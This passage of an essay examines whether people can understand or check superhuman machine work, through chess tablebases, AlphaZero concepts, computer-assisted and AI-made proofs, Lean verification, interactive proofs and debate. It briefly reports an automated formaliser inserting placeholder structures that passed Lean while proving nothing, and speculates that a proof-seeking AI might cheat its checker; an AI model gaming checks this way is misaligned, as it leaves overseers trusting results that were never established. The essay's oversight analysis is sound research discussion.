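Yet none of this helps Krabbé, because both measures ignore how much calculation is needed. To an observer who knows the rules and can calculate without limit, the table has zero entropy, since nothing in it could surprise them. Kolmogorov complexity counts the length of a program and ignores how long it runs. So the claim that nothing comes out that was not put in is true, but it is about the length of the shortest description, and a short description may take months of computing to unpack.

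Eliezer Yudkowsky addressed a similar confusion in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008). Some people had argued that an AI can't improve itself very far because a program can't produce anything much more complex than itself. Yudkowsky replied, in essence, that this kind of complexity sets no useful limit on intelligence, since a short program can have very elaborate consequences if it runs for long enough.

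### Counting the work as well as the length

In the 1980s Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed a measure that includes running time. The *logical depth* of x is the time taken by the fastest program that prints x, among programs no more than s bits longer than the shortest one:

depth_s(x) = min { time(p) : U(p) = x and |p| ≤ K(x) + s }.

The million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. The coin tosses are shallow too, since the shortest program just copies them out. A deep object has a short description that takes a long time to unpack. As far as anyone knows, the seven-piece tablebase is deep.

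A small output can be shallow by Bennett's definition even if finding it took a great deal of searching. Whether a given position is a win takes one bit to state, and a trivial program can print that bit at once. The depth lies in the relation between a great many positions and their answers. An overseer who sees one recommendation is like someone who sees a single entry from the table, because neither can tell from it how much work was needed to produce it.

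Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that also depends on who is looking. Their observer can use only programs that finish within a time limit T. From these it picks the program P* that gives the shortest total description of the data X, counting both the program and the details that the program fails to predict:

P* = argmin { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }, over programs P that run within time T.

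The length of P* is the *epiplexity* of X, written S_T(X). It measures the structure this observer can extract. The remaining part, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to the observer.

The ending of rook and bishop against two knights illustrates the division between epiplexity and time-bounded entropy. The stronger side wins in 95% of positions. Suppose an observer has to record the result, win or not, for a billion of them. If it knows only the 95% figure, it needs about 0.29 bits per position, or 286 million bits in all. Now suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that it finds rules of thumb that take a million bits to write down and reduce the bits needed to record the results to 150 million. The total falls to 151 million bits. If no better program runs in the time allowed, the epiplexity is a million bits and the time-bounded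 entropy is 150 million. An observer with no time limit could run the backward calculation and would have nothing left to record.

So the same table can be fully predictable to one observer and mostly noise to another. Finzi and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for secure pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random key into a long string that no reasonably fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. For an observer limited to such tests, a string of n digits has almost n bits of entropy and almost no structure to learn, although its Shannon entropy is only the length of the key. Other simple rules do produce learnable structure. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a few fixed rules, some patterns travel and collide in regular ways. An observer who can't simulate the whole grid benefits from learning about those patterns, even though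 they aren't part of the rules.

This helps the argument about inputs, because it allows an output to contain more for a limited observer to learn than the inputs seemed to. Epiplexity doesn't measure human understanding, though. Finzi and colleagues estimate it by training neural networks, and the structure a network extracts may consist of millions of weights that no person can interpret.

### Brute facts and missing textbooks

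David Manheim, who writes about AI risk, asked in an online essay whether people could make sense of a superintelligence's work. He offered chess as a reassuring example, since people can follow a superhuman program's games even if the play seems alien. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that this isn't true of tablebases, which a computer builds by checking every possible move. When a tablebase plays out a mate in fifty, Gwern thinks any feeling of understanding it is largely an illusion. The moves are brute facts that depend on the entire tree of possible games, not on a small idea such as a fork (one piece attacking two others at once). Gwern compares them to the billionth digit of pi and suspects that no mind, however intelligent, could explain them.

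If Gwern is right, the third premise of the argument from comprehensible inputs is false when "understand" means grasping, because a chain of simple steps from simple rules has led to something nobody can grasp. But a superintelligence would be in the same position as Krabbé, except that it could look things up faster, so this wouldn't put people below the machine in the way the ants were below their humans.

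Manheim answered that tablebases come from exhaustive search, not greater intelligence, so they are a poor guide to what a superintelligence could do. A machine can list every chess position with seven pieces, but there are far too many possible viruses or nanomachines for any machine to list. If the best designs can be found only by exhaustive search, a superintelligence won't find them either. But if something more like intuition can find them, a superintelligence might well do things that people cannot understand.

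This is a good reason not to expect tablebases for medicine or engineering, but opaque results could still be common there. A program with good judgment about which possibilities to examine can search a small part of an enormous space, and its choice may still depend on thousands of comparisons that nobody can condense into a reason.

Another participant in the discussion suggested that present-day AI may just be too stupid to write a good textbook on these endings, and that there may be an elegant way to see them that nobody has found. Chess history offers some support. In the late 1970s the American grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win with a queen against a rook defended by Ken Thompson's tablebase. He failed to win the first game within the fifty moves the rules allow, studied the ending, and won the second with no moves to spare. The grandmaster John Nunn later wrote three books based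 on a close study of the tables. Tablebases also refuted an 1851 claim that a knight could hold out against two bishops in a fortress, and players easily learned that the bishops win.

These successes come from endings with four or five pieces, and in many cases the players learned a general method or result without a reason for each move. Nobody has done anything comparable for the 517-move win. But Gwern's comparison with pi is weaker than it looks. Many mathematicians had assumed that finding a distant digit of pi meant calculating all the earlier ones, until Simon Plouffe found a formula in 1995 that skips them, at least in base 2 or base 16. The formula doesn't explain why the digit is what it is, but it shows that a shortcut can go unnoticed for centuries.

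Sometimes people can also settle for a worse solution that they do understand. Griffiths's example is the Rubik's cube. Every scrambled cube has a solution of at most twenty moves, but those solutions come from a vast search and have little visible structure. The fastest human solvers take around fifty moves, using memorised sequences and intermediate goals such as finishing one side. Choosing the longer solution does little harm with a toy, but passing over a machine's better solution might do great harm if it were a treatment for a fast-moving disease.

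### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, also started with only the rules. Its neural network takes in a position and gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result. The program uses these numbers to guide a search through likely continuations. It plays games against itself, then adjusts the network toward the moves the search ranked highest and the actual results of the games. After many rounds it plays far better than any human.

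Finzi and colleagues present AlphaZero as a puzzle for information theory. The rules of chess and the training method are easy to describe, so by Shannon's or Kolmogorov's measure the program has learned almost nothing, yet the trained network is large and its play is superhuman. Unlike a tablebase, the network can't store a separate answer for every position, because a full board allows too many. It has to rely on patterns, which people may be able to learn.

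*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. This is encouraging for anyone worried about alien concepts, since it suggests that learning to play chess well leads different learners to some of the same ideas, but it doesn't show what else is in the network.

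Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for the remainder, the concepts that the machine uses and people don't. They treat a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, which means a list of weights v that gives each position a score. Their search for new concepts had several stages:

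1. They chose where in the network to look. They fed it 17,184 positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games, and compared how many independent directions of activity each set produced. In two of the late layers AlphaZero's games produced more, which suggested that those layers held something missing from human play.
2. They took a position and recorded the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred, along with inferior lines that it had considered and rejected.
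3. They looked for the simplest v that scored the preferred line at least as high as the inferior one at every step.
4. They tested whether each concept was teachable, by checking that another AI program improved faster at such positions after training on examples of it.
5. They discarded concepts that human games could account for about as well as AlphaZero's games.
6. They found further positions in which AlphaZero's best play fitted the same concept, and turned these into puzzles.

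The third stage is an optimisation problem. If z⁺ₜ stands for the network's activity at step t of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ for its activity at the same step of the inferior line, the task is to

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Making it small tends to set most weights to zero, so the concept depends on few features. One also has to exclude the solution in which every weight is zero, since it satisfies all the inequalities. Suppose the activity consisted of three numbers, (2, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (2, 1, 4) in the inferior one. The weights (0, 1, 0) would score them 5 and 1, and the concept would be whatever the second number responds to. When a plan works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.

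Four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions, then tried some of the puzzles without help, saw AlphaZero's moves, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. In one example, White has a strong attack against the enemy king, and most players would continue by capturing a pawn with the rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen to c1 and begins moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on Black and gives it time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

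The grandmasters agreed with AlphaZero's choices more often after the teaching than before it, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated the plans. Schut and colleagues say only that their results "suggest" an improvement, which is reasonable with four participants. If the teaching had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would still do better one time in sixteen. Players were also scored on their agreement with AlphaZero, so they could improve by getting used to the kind of surprising move it tends to choose, without knowing why the move is good.

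The fourth stage limits the result more than the sample size does. The method discarded any concept it couldn't teach to another program, so the grandmasters never saw the ones they were most likely to find incomprehensible. It would also have missed concepts that don't correspond to a single direction in the network. The study therefore shows that the very best players can learn some of the concepts that AlphaZero uses and people didn't know, but it leaves open how many of the others they could learn.

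Schut and colleagues also found that the new concepts often combined known chess ideas in ways that went against the usual principles, and they suggest that AlphaZero doesn't share human habits about which ideas matter in which positions. They had trouble naming the concepts without oversimplifying them, so they taught by example. A grandmaster who finds the right plan in a new position has the predictive part of grasping, even if he struggles with the explanatory part.

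### What Go players made of move 37

The best-known machine move comes from Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation. Its 37th move in the second game was a stone on the fifth line from the edge, higher than professionals would normally play at that stage. The move astonished Lee and the commentators, and Schut and colleagues use it as their main example of knowledge that only a machine had. This version of AlphaGo had learned from human games before it played against itself, so its inputs included more than the rules, but humans could still understand all of them.

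Manheim wasn't sure whether the move was beyond the concepts of Go experts or just a new style they could absorb by rethinking the game. The second view has held up fairly well. Professionals now discuss the move in ordinary terms, such as the influence it gave AlphaGo's stones toward the center. They routinely study with Go programs and have taken up openings their teachers would have discouraged, including very early invasions of the corner. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined decades of professional games and found that human moves, as judged by a strong Go program, improved after AlphaGo appeared.

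Some of that rise may be memorisation. A program will rate players' opening moves highly if they copy its own, whether or not they know what the moves are for. The reasons that people now give for move 37 may also have little to do with how AlphaGo chose it, since the program compared estimated chances of winning, which doesn't require a reason in words. But a reason can be good without matching the program's calculation. If it helps players choose well in positions they haven't seen a program play, they have grasped something true about Go.

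### No explanation, or none yet

A move that nobody can explain may have no short explanation, or it may have one that nobody has found. In 2016, move 37 might have looked like either. It is hard to tell which from the outside, for a mathematical reason. Finzi and colleagues cite a theorem by Gregory Chaitin which implies that any given formal system has a fixed limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, and can't prove that any particular string is more complex than that, even though nearly all long strings are.

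The rules of chess and the program that builds the tablebase already give a short description of it, so the relevant question is whether there is an explanation that is both short and quick to use. In principle, one could find out by running every short program with a time limit, but the number of programs doubles with each added bit, and the search soon becomes hopeless. A more practical test is to train a small, fast program on part of a table and see how well it predicts the rest. Good predictions would show that the table has structure someone might learn to teach, but bad ones may only mean that the training method was poor.

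What an overseer should do depends on whether an explanation is undiscovered or doesn't exist. Better teaching or interpretability research may eventually uncover an undiscovered explanation, as it did for some of AlphaZero's plans. If no explanation exists, people have to rely on checking instead. Tablebases are easy to check because the rules of chess define a win and a second program can verify every entry. AlphaZero's retreat to c1 can't be verified this way because there are too many pieces on the board for any tablebase. A player who doesn't see the point of the move has to rely on analysis by other programs, AlphaZero's record, or the outcome of the game.

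## Mathematical proofs made by machines

Analysis by other chess programs can show that AlphaZero was probably right to retreat its queen, but only a proof could make this certain. A mathematical proof starts from axioms that people know well, and each step follows from earlier ones by an agreed rule. A machine-made proof therefore satisfies the first two premises of the argument from comprehensible inputs. Yet since 1976 computers have helped produce proofs too long for anyone to read. In November 2026, people vouched for two AI-made proofs while admitting that they did not fully understand them.

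### The four-colour theorem

While colouring a map of the counties of England in 1852, Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours were enough to give different colours to any two counties that shared a stretch of border, not just a corner. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved that four colours are enough for every flat map, using about 1,200 hours of computer time.

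Their proof supposes that some maps need five colours and considers the smallest of them, the one with the fewest countries. This map can't contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, shrinking that country to a point would leave a map with one country fewer, so four colours would be enough. The neighbours would use at most three of those colours, leaving one for the country when it was put back, so the original map wouldn't need five. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries *reducible* if an argument of this kind shows that the smallest five-colour map can't contain it.

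The theorem follows if every map contains at least one reducible arrangement. A proof of this can start by giving each country a score of 6 minus the number of its neighbours. If three countries meet at every corner, and the outside counts as a country, the scores add up to 12. (A cube has six faces with four neighbours each, so its scores add up to 6 × 2 = 12.) So at least one country has a positive score, which means it has five neighbours or fewer. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published arguments for countries with four and five neighbours, but in 1890 Percy Heawood found a mistake in the argument for five.

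Appel and Haken replaced the faulty case with well over a thousand larger arrangements. They drew up rules for moving points between countries without changing the total of 12, then went through the ways a country could still end up with a positive score. Each of these contained one of their arrangements. A computer then went through the possible colourings of the countries around each arrangement and showed that the arrangements were reducible.

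Other mathematicians could repeat the computer's part of Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem with their own programs. The part done by hand caused more problems, and Appel and Haken published a corrected version in 1989. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read the proof in the 1990s, but gave up and constructed a simpler one with 633 arrangements. In their proof, a computer also did the work that Appel and Haken had done by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, finished a formal version, and the proof checker Coq, a small program that verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language, accepted all of it.

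Many mathematicians found the computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem disappointing. Paul Halmos wrote in 1990 that people had learned very little from the proof, which he likened to consulting an oracle. He hoped that within a century someone would find the right concepts and prove the theorem in a couple of pages. Gonthier did learn something from formalising the proof, because he couldn't appeal to pictures and had to find a new way to describe maps.

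### A proof that nobody can survey

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepts Appel and Haken's four-colour theorem has changed what "proof" means. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can check it herself from beginning to end. Nobody can do this with the computer's part of the four-colour proof. People believe that part because a computer ran the check successfully, which Tymoczko regarded as a kind of experiment. In his view, people therefore knew the theorem partly from experience.

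Tymoczko imagined a Martian mathematician called Simon, who wins everyone's trust with brilliant proofs that others can follow. Later Simon announces results whose proofs are too long for humans, and his admirers start writing "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. That step is an appeal to authority, and Tymoczko thought the computer's report had the same logical role in Appel and Haken's proof. People have better grounds for trusting a computer than a Martian, but those grounds are also empirical.

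Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that ordinary proofs already depend on experience in this way. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper relies on her eyesight, her memory and the written digits staying the same. Paul Teller replied that surveying is how people find out whether they have a proof, not part of what a proof is. On his view, a computer gives them another way to find out without changing the concept of proof. Mathematicians had also long relied on one another. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up more than ten thousand pages by about a hundred authors, each of whom trusts parts that colleagues checked.

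These replies seem right about whether people know that the theorem is true. They do much less to answer Halmos, whose complaint would stand even if the computer never made a mistake. But his complaint applies to only part of the proof. Anyone who has followed the case of three neighbours can see why Appel and Haken's strategy works, but still has no explanation for why so many larger arrangements all turn out to be reducible.

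### Two colours for 7,825 numbers

A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. In the 1980s Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this can be done for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825.

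7,825 is the largest number in seven Pythagorean triples, including one with 625 and 7,800 and another with 5,180 and 5,865. If 625 and 7,800 are red and 5,180 and 5,865 are blue, then 7,825 can't be either colour without completing a triple of one colour. Heule and colleagues had to show that every colouring of the smaller numbers either leaves no colour for 7,825 or already contains a triple of one colour. There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour all the numbers, which is a number with 2,356 digits.

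They turned the problem into a logical formula. Each number has a variable that is true if the number is red and false if it is blue, and each triple contributes two conditions, or clauses. For 3, 4 and 5 these are:

- x₃ or x₄ or x₅ (at least one is red)
- not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅ (at least one is blue)

The numbers up to 7,825 contain 9,472 triples, so the formula has 18,944 clauses. A program called a SAT solver looks for values that satisfy them all. It tries some values and works out which others must follow. If 3 and 4 are red, for example, 5 must be blue, and if 12 is also blue, 13 must be red, because 5, 12 and 13 form a triple. When the solver reaches a contradiction, it records a new clause that rules out the combination that caused it. Heule and colleagues split the problem into many cases, which 800 processors worked through in about two days.

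The list of recorded clauses is the proof, and it takes up about 200 terabytes, almost eleven times as much as the seven-piece chess tablebase. To check a new clause, a program assumes the clause is false and works out what follows from the earlier clauses. If it reaches a contradiction, the clause is sound. Luís Cruz-Filipe, João Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp later verified the result with a checker they had proved correct in Coq. They also proved that the formula expresses the original problem.

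Graham paid the $100, but nobody has explained why the limit is 7,825. In *The Science of Brute Force* (2017), Heule and Kullmann defend such results on practical grounds. They argue that knowing whether a safety system can fail matters more than understanding why, as long as people can trust the answer.

### What a proof checker does

Simon's admirers had to take his word because they couldn't examine his longer proofs. They could have asked him to write the proofs in a formal language that a program can check. Recent AI systems have done this in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean file contains definitions, a theorem and a proof. A small part of Lean called the kernel verifies each step of the proof, so even an unreliable program or person can help find it.

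Even 2 + 2 = 4 needs a few steps. Lean constructs the natural numbers from 0 and an operation S that gives the next number, so 2 is S(S(0)). Two rules define addition: a + 0 = a, and a + S(b) = S(a + b). The kernel can therefore work out that

2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4.

A research proof has a vast number of steps at about this level. The resulting increase in length is called the de Bruijn factor, which is the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the human one (the blog Computational Complexity, 2026).

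Anyone who relies on the checker must still trust the kernel and the computer it runs on. Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, but programmers have written several kernels in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. Deliberate cheating is harder to guard against. A member of the Lean community (2025) recalled that when somebody proposed a blockchain for verified proofs, other members immediately found ways to cheat it. An AI trained to get its proofs accepted might also find ways to cheat.

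The checker also doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one its author meant. In Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0, because there are no negative natural numbers. A person who forgets this may write a theorem about subtraction that doesn't mean what they intended, and Lean will still certify a proof of it.

*Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) gives a more serious example. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. When a research team had an automated system formalise the disproof, Lean's libraries lacked the number theory it needed, so the system filled the gap with placeholder structures that passed the checker but proved nothing. Another team completed a formalisation, but only by assuming the two deepest results without proof. Finding problems like these takes someone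 who knows what the definitions and assumptions should be.

### Two arguments for one theorem

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) presented a proof from an unreleased model that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI published a paper in English and a formal proof in Lean.

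Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the paper with the Lean code and found that they contain different arguments. At one point the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest theorem in the Lean code uses five, because it adds up a different series. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code gives no assurance that the paper is right, though they do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks that the code contains a solution, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

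Bastounis and colleagues use school algebra to show how such a mismatch can arise. Suppose someone claims that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². The claim is true, but the factorization is wrong and should be (x + 1)(x − 1)². When the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. A reader who knew only the English argument and that Lean had accepted the proof would believe a false explanation of a true theorem.

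A formal check can make the central claim of an AI system's recommendation certain without supporting the explanation that comes with it, and the people overseeing the system may well read only the explanation. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their result is about all possible texts, so an expert can still compare one paper with its code.

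### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, out of roughly 4,000 that it had given to a single model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that a result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its paid product. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. OpenAI included complete Lean proofs for 42%, or about 156 problems. As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

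One of the formally checked results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs where its value is 0) determine how far the prime numbers stray from their predicted spacing. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter have real part exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, whereas mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a thin, narrowing sliver. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which leaves little room for a mismatch between the statement and the intended claim. Someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check.

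The 199-page paper on this result describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Specialists can start from both methods, which makes the proof less alien than its length suggests. The number theorist Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, called the result very strong and said no one had imagined proving it without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

More than half of the problems had no complete Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for errors less than a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), and by 10 October another 14 proofs had needed repairs. Some claims also depend on other new results from the release. For example, a manuscript on whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two that were still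 unconfirmed on that date, so a serious mistake in either would undermine the manuscript too.

In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the share with formal proofs at about 42%. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thought some proofs not checked in Lean would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Others had trouble with the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on a favourite problem.

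OpenAI announced further results on 26 October, including a claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow any algorithm must be on certain problems. OpenAI published the disproof with a Lean version, and Inc. Russia reported that three complexity theorists, two of whom had helped to formulate the hypothesis in 1999, would examine it. Another result shows that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists in a strict mathematical sense.

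A committee of five physicists vouched for the Yang–Mills proof on 10 November after confirming that about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem. OpenAI had not yet released the 1,147-page version in ordinary language. The committee had seen it but had not followed the whole derivation, and wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" it, Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports.

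### The Riemann hypothesis, proved before anyone could explain it

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, or 340,000 pages at fifty lines a page.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that, in his checks, all 175,187 files compiled and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A check with a second kernel, written independently of Lean's own, also found no errors. The day after the announcement, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof of the original hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

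Alpöge chose the approach, but he was not yet an expert in the parts that Claude had worked out, and he warned that his summary of them "might make zero sense". Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who was 98 or 99% certain of the proof but said that mathematicians had really wanted to know why the hypothesis was true. Few had doubted that it was. The certificate gives a firm basis to a large body of work that assumed the hypothesis, but it doesn't supply the new ideas that people had hoped for from a proof. Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Calegari defended Alpöge and wrote that work on the hypothesis could now begin.

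Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof, cutting it from 17 million lines to about 76,000. The shorter version proves the same theorems, and six kernels accepted it. Most of the original lines were therefore unnecessary, and the proof's length had been a poor guide to how hard the argument is. Rubinstein has also drafted a guide for human readers with the help of several AI systems. The 22 November version is 265 pages long and reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms, none of which it proves outright.

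This kind of work may not always end in understanding, but it did with the Erdős conjecture. Nine mathematicians checked the model's disproof and put it into terms that others could use. Park reports that experts first had to discuss, simplify and improve the argument. The disproof used known tools from a distant part of number theory, so it contained an idea for them to find. Mathematicians have had access to the 200-terabyte proof for a decade without reaching a similar understanding, perhaps because the proof contains no idea beyond the search itself.

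### Checking by random questions

A proof checker goes through every step, so a longer proof takes longer to check. In the 1980s Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and independently László Babai, found that a checker can sometimes avoid going through every step by asking questions. In an *interactive proof*, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with very little. The prover may lie, and the verifier can choose its questions at random.

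Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson devised a simple example. A graph is a set of numbered dots with lines between some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the dots of one can turn it into the other. Let graph A be a hexagon and graph B two separate triangles. Both have six dots and six lines, and every dot has two lines. The prover claims that A and B are not isomorphic, and the verifier tests the claim like this:

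1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B.
2. It renumbers the dots of the chosen graph at random and sends the prover the resulting list of lines.
3. The prover has to say which graph the list came from.

Suppose the list is 1–4, 1–6, 2–5, 2–6, 3–4, 3–5. Starting from dot 1, the prover can trace 1, 4, 3, 5, 2, 6 and back to 1. This is a single loop through all six dots, so the answer is A. A prover can always answer correctly if the graphs differ. If they were isomorphic, a renumbered copy of A would look just like a renumbered copy of B, and the prover could only guess. Its chance of guessing right twenty times in a row would be less than one in a million.

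Anyone can see the difference between a hexagon and two triangles, but the same test works on graphs with thousands of dots, where the verifier may not know how they differ even after twenty correct answers. The test depends on keeping the coin secret, since a prover that could read the verifier's memory would pass every time.

To define interactive proofs in general, computer scientists require that an honest prover can get a true statement accepted with probability at least 2/3, and that no prover can get a false one accepted with probability above 1/3. Repeating the test makes both kinds of error as rare as anyone likes. IP is the class of problems that have such proofs when the verifier's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory limited in the same way, however long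 it takes. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that

IP = PSPACE.

PSPACE includes many problems that seem to need an astronomical amount of time to solve, such as determining who wins certain board games on boards of any size when the number of moves has a reasonable limit. A machine that could determine the winner could convince a person with a laptop that its answer was correct, even if the person had no reason to trust the machine.

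The method behind the theorem turns logic into arithmetic. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then f(x, y) = x + y − xy equals 1 when "x or y" is true and 0 when it is false. The sum of f over all four combinations is the number of ways to make the formula true, which is 3. The verifier can test this total without adding up the four terms:

1. The prover sends a formula for f(x, 0) + f(x, 1). An honest prover sends x + 1. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and gets 1 + 2 = 3, as claimed.
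2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 5, at which the prover's formula gives 6.
3. The prover sends a formula for f(5, y). An honest prover sends 5 − 4y. Putting in 0 and 1 gives 5 + 1 = 6, which agrees with the previous value.
4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 3, at which this formula gives −7. It then works out f(5, 3) = 5 + 3 − 15 = −7 for itself and accepts.

A prover who claimed that the total was 4 would first have to send a false formula, such as 2x + 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula almost certainly gives the wrong value at a random x (here 11 instead of 6). The prover then needs another false formula to defend that value, and the verifier detects the lie in its own final calculation unless one of the random choices landed on a crossing point. For a formula with a hundred variables, the sum has about 10³⁰ terms, but the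 conversation takes only a hundred rounds. Shamir showed how to extend the method to every problem in PSPACE.

The verifier ends up nearly certain of the total, but it can't learn from f(5, 3) = −7 why the total is what it is. If a single symbol in the formula changed, the verifier couldn't work out the new total without starting a new conversation. It understands the total no better than the clerk does, though it has done far less work and, unlike her, has learned that the answer is right.

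### Claims without a formal statement

Park proposes that when an AI system's reasoning has serious consequences, the system should have to state the decisive claims in a form that a machine can check. Independent experts could then test those claims without relying on the system's account of why it is right. Engineers already check some software this way. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof assumes, among other things, that the processor works correctly.

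Park concedes that a valid proof can still rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question. Outside mathematics and software, these problems account for most of the difficulty. If a superintelligence recommended a vaccination schedule during an epidemic, a checker could certify that no other schedule leads to fewer deaths in a particular model of the disease. It couldn't certify that the real disease spreads as it does in the model, or that deaths are the only thing people want the schedule to reduce.

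Interactive proofs don't remove this difficulty. The verifier caught the lying prover because it could compute f(5, 3) itself. Without that final check, the prover could have given any consistent set of answers undetected, and an epidemic has no formula like f that a verifier could use to make this check.

*AI Safety via Debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes that two AI systems argue for opposite answers and narrow their disagreement to a single point that a human judge can settle. In theory, if both sides play perfectly and the judge is always right about such points, debate can settle any question in PSPACE. But people judge facts less reliably than arithmetic, and a disagreement over a vaccine may depend on a measurement that nobody has made.

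## Images in which neural networks find what people cannot see

In chess and mathematics, people can't follow the machine's calculation because it is very long. A neural network can classify a photograph in a fraction of a second, and people can look at the same photograph for as long as they like. Yet some medical images let a network draw a correct conclusion that specialists can't, even though they have spent their careers looking at such images.

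### A patient's sex in a photograph of the eye

Doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease, but they had never learned to tell a patient's sex from the picture. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) describes networks trained at Google on nearly 1.8 million retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. Each network began with random values for its 22 million adjustable numbers, and no one specified which features of the image it should use. For every photograph, the training program compared the network's answer with the patient's record and changed the numbers slightly to reduce the error.

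On photographs of about 13,000 new patients, the networks predicted sex with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97. This means that, given randomly chosen photographs of one man and one woman, the networks would give the man's the higher "male" score 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The networks also estimated age to within about 3.3 years on average, while guessing the average age for everyone would have been off by about 7.

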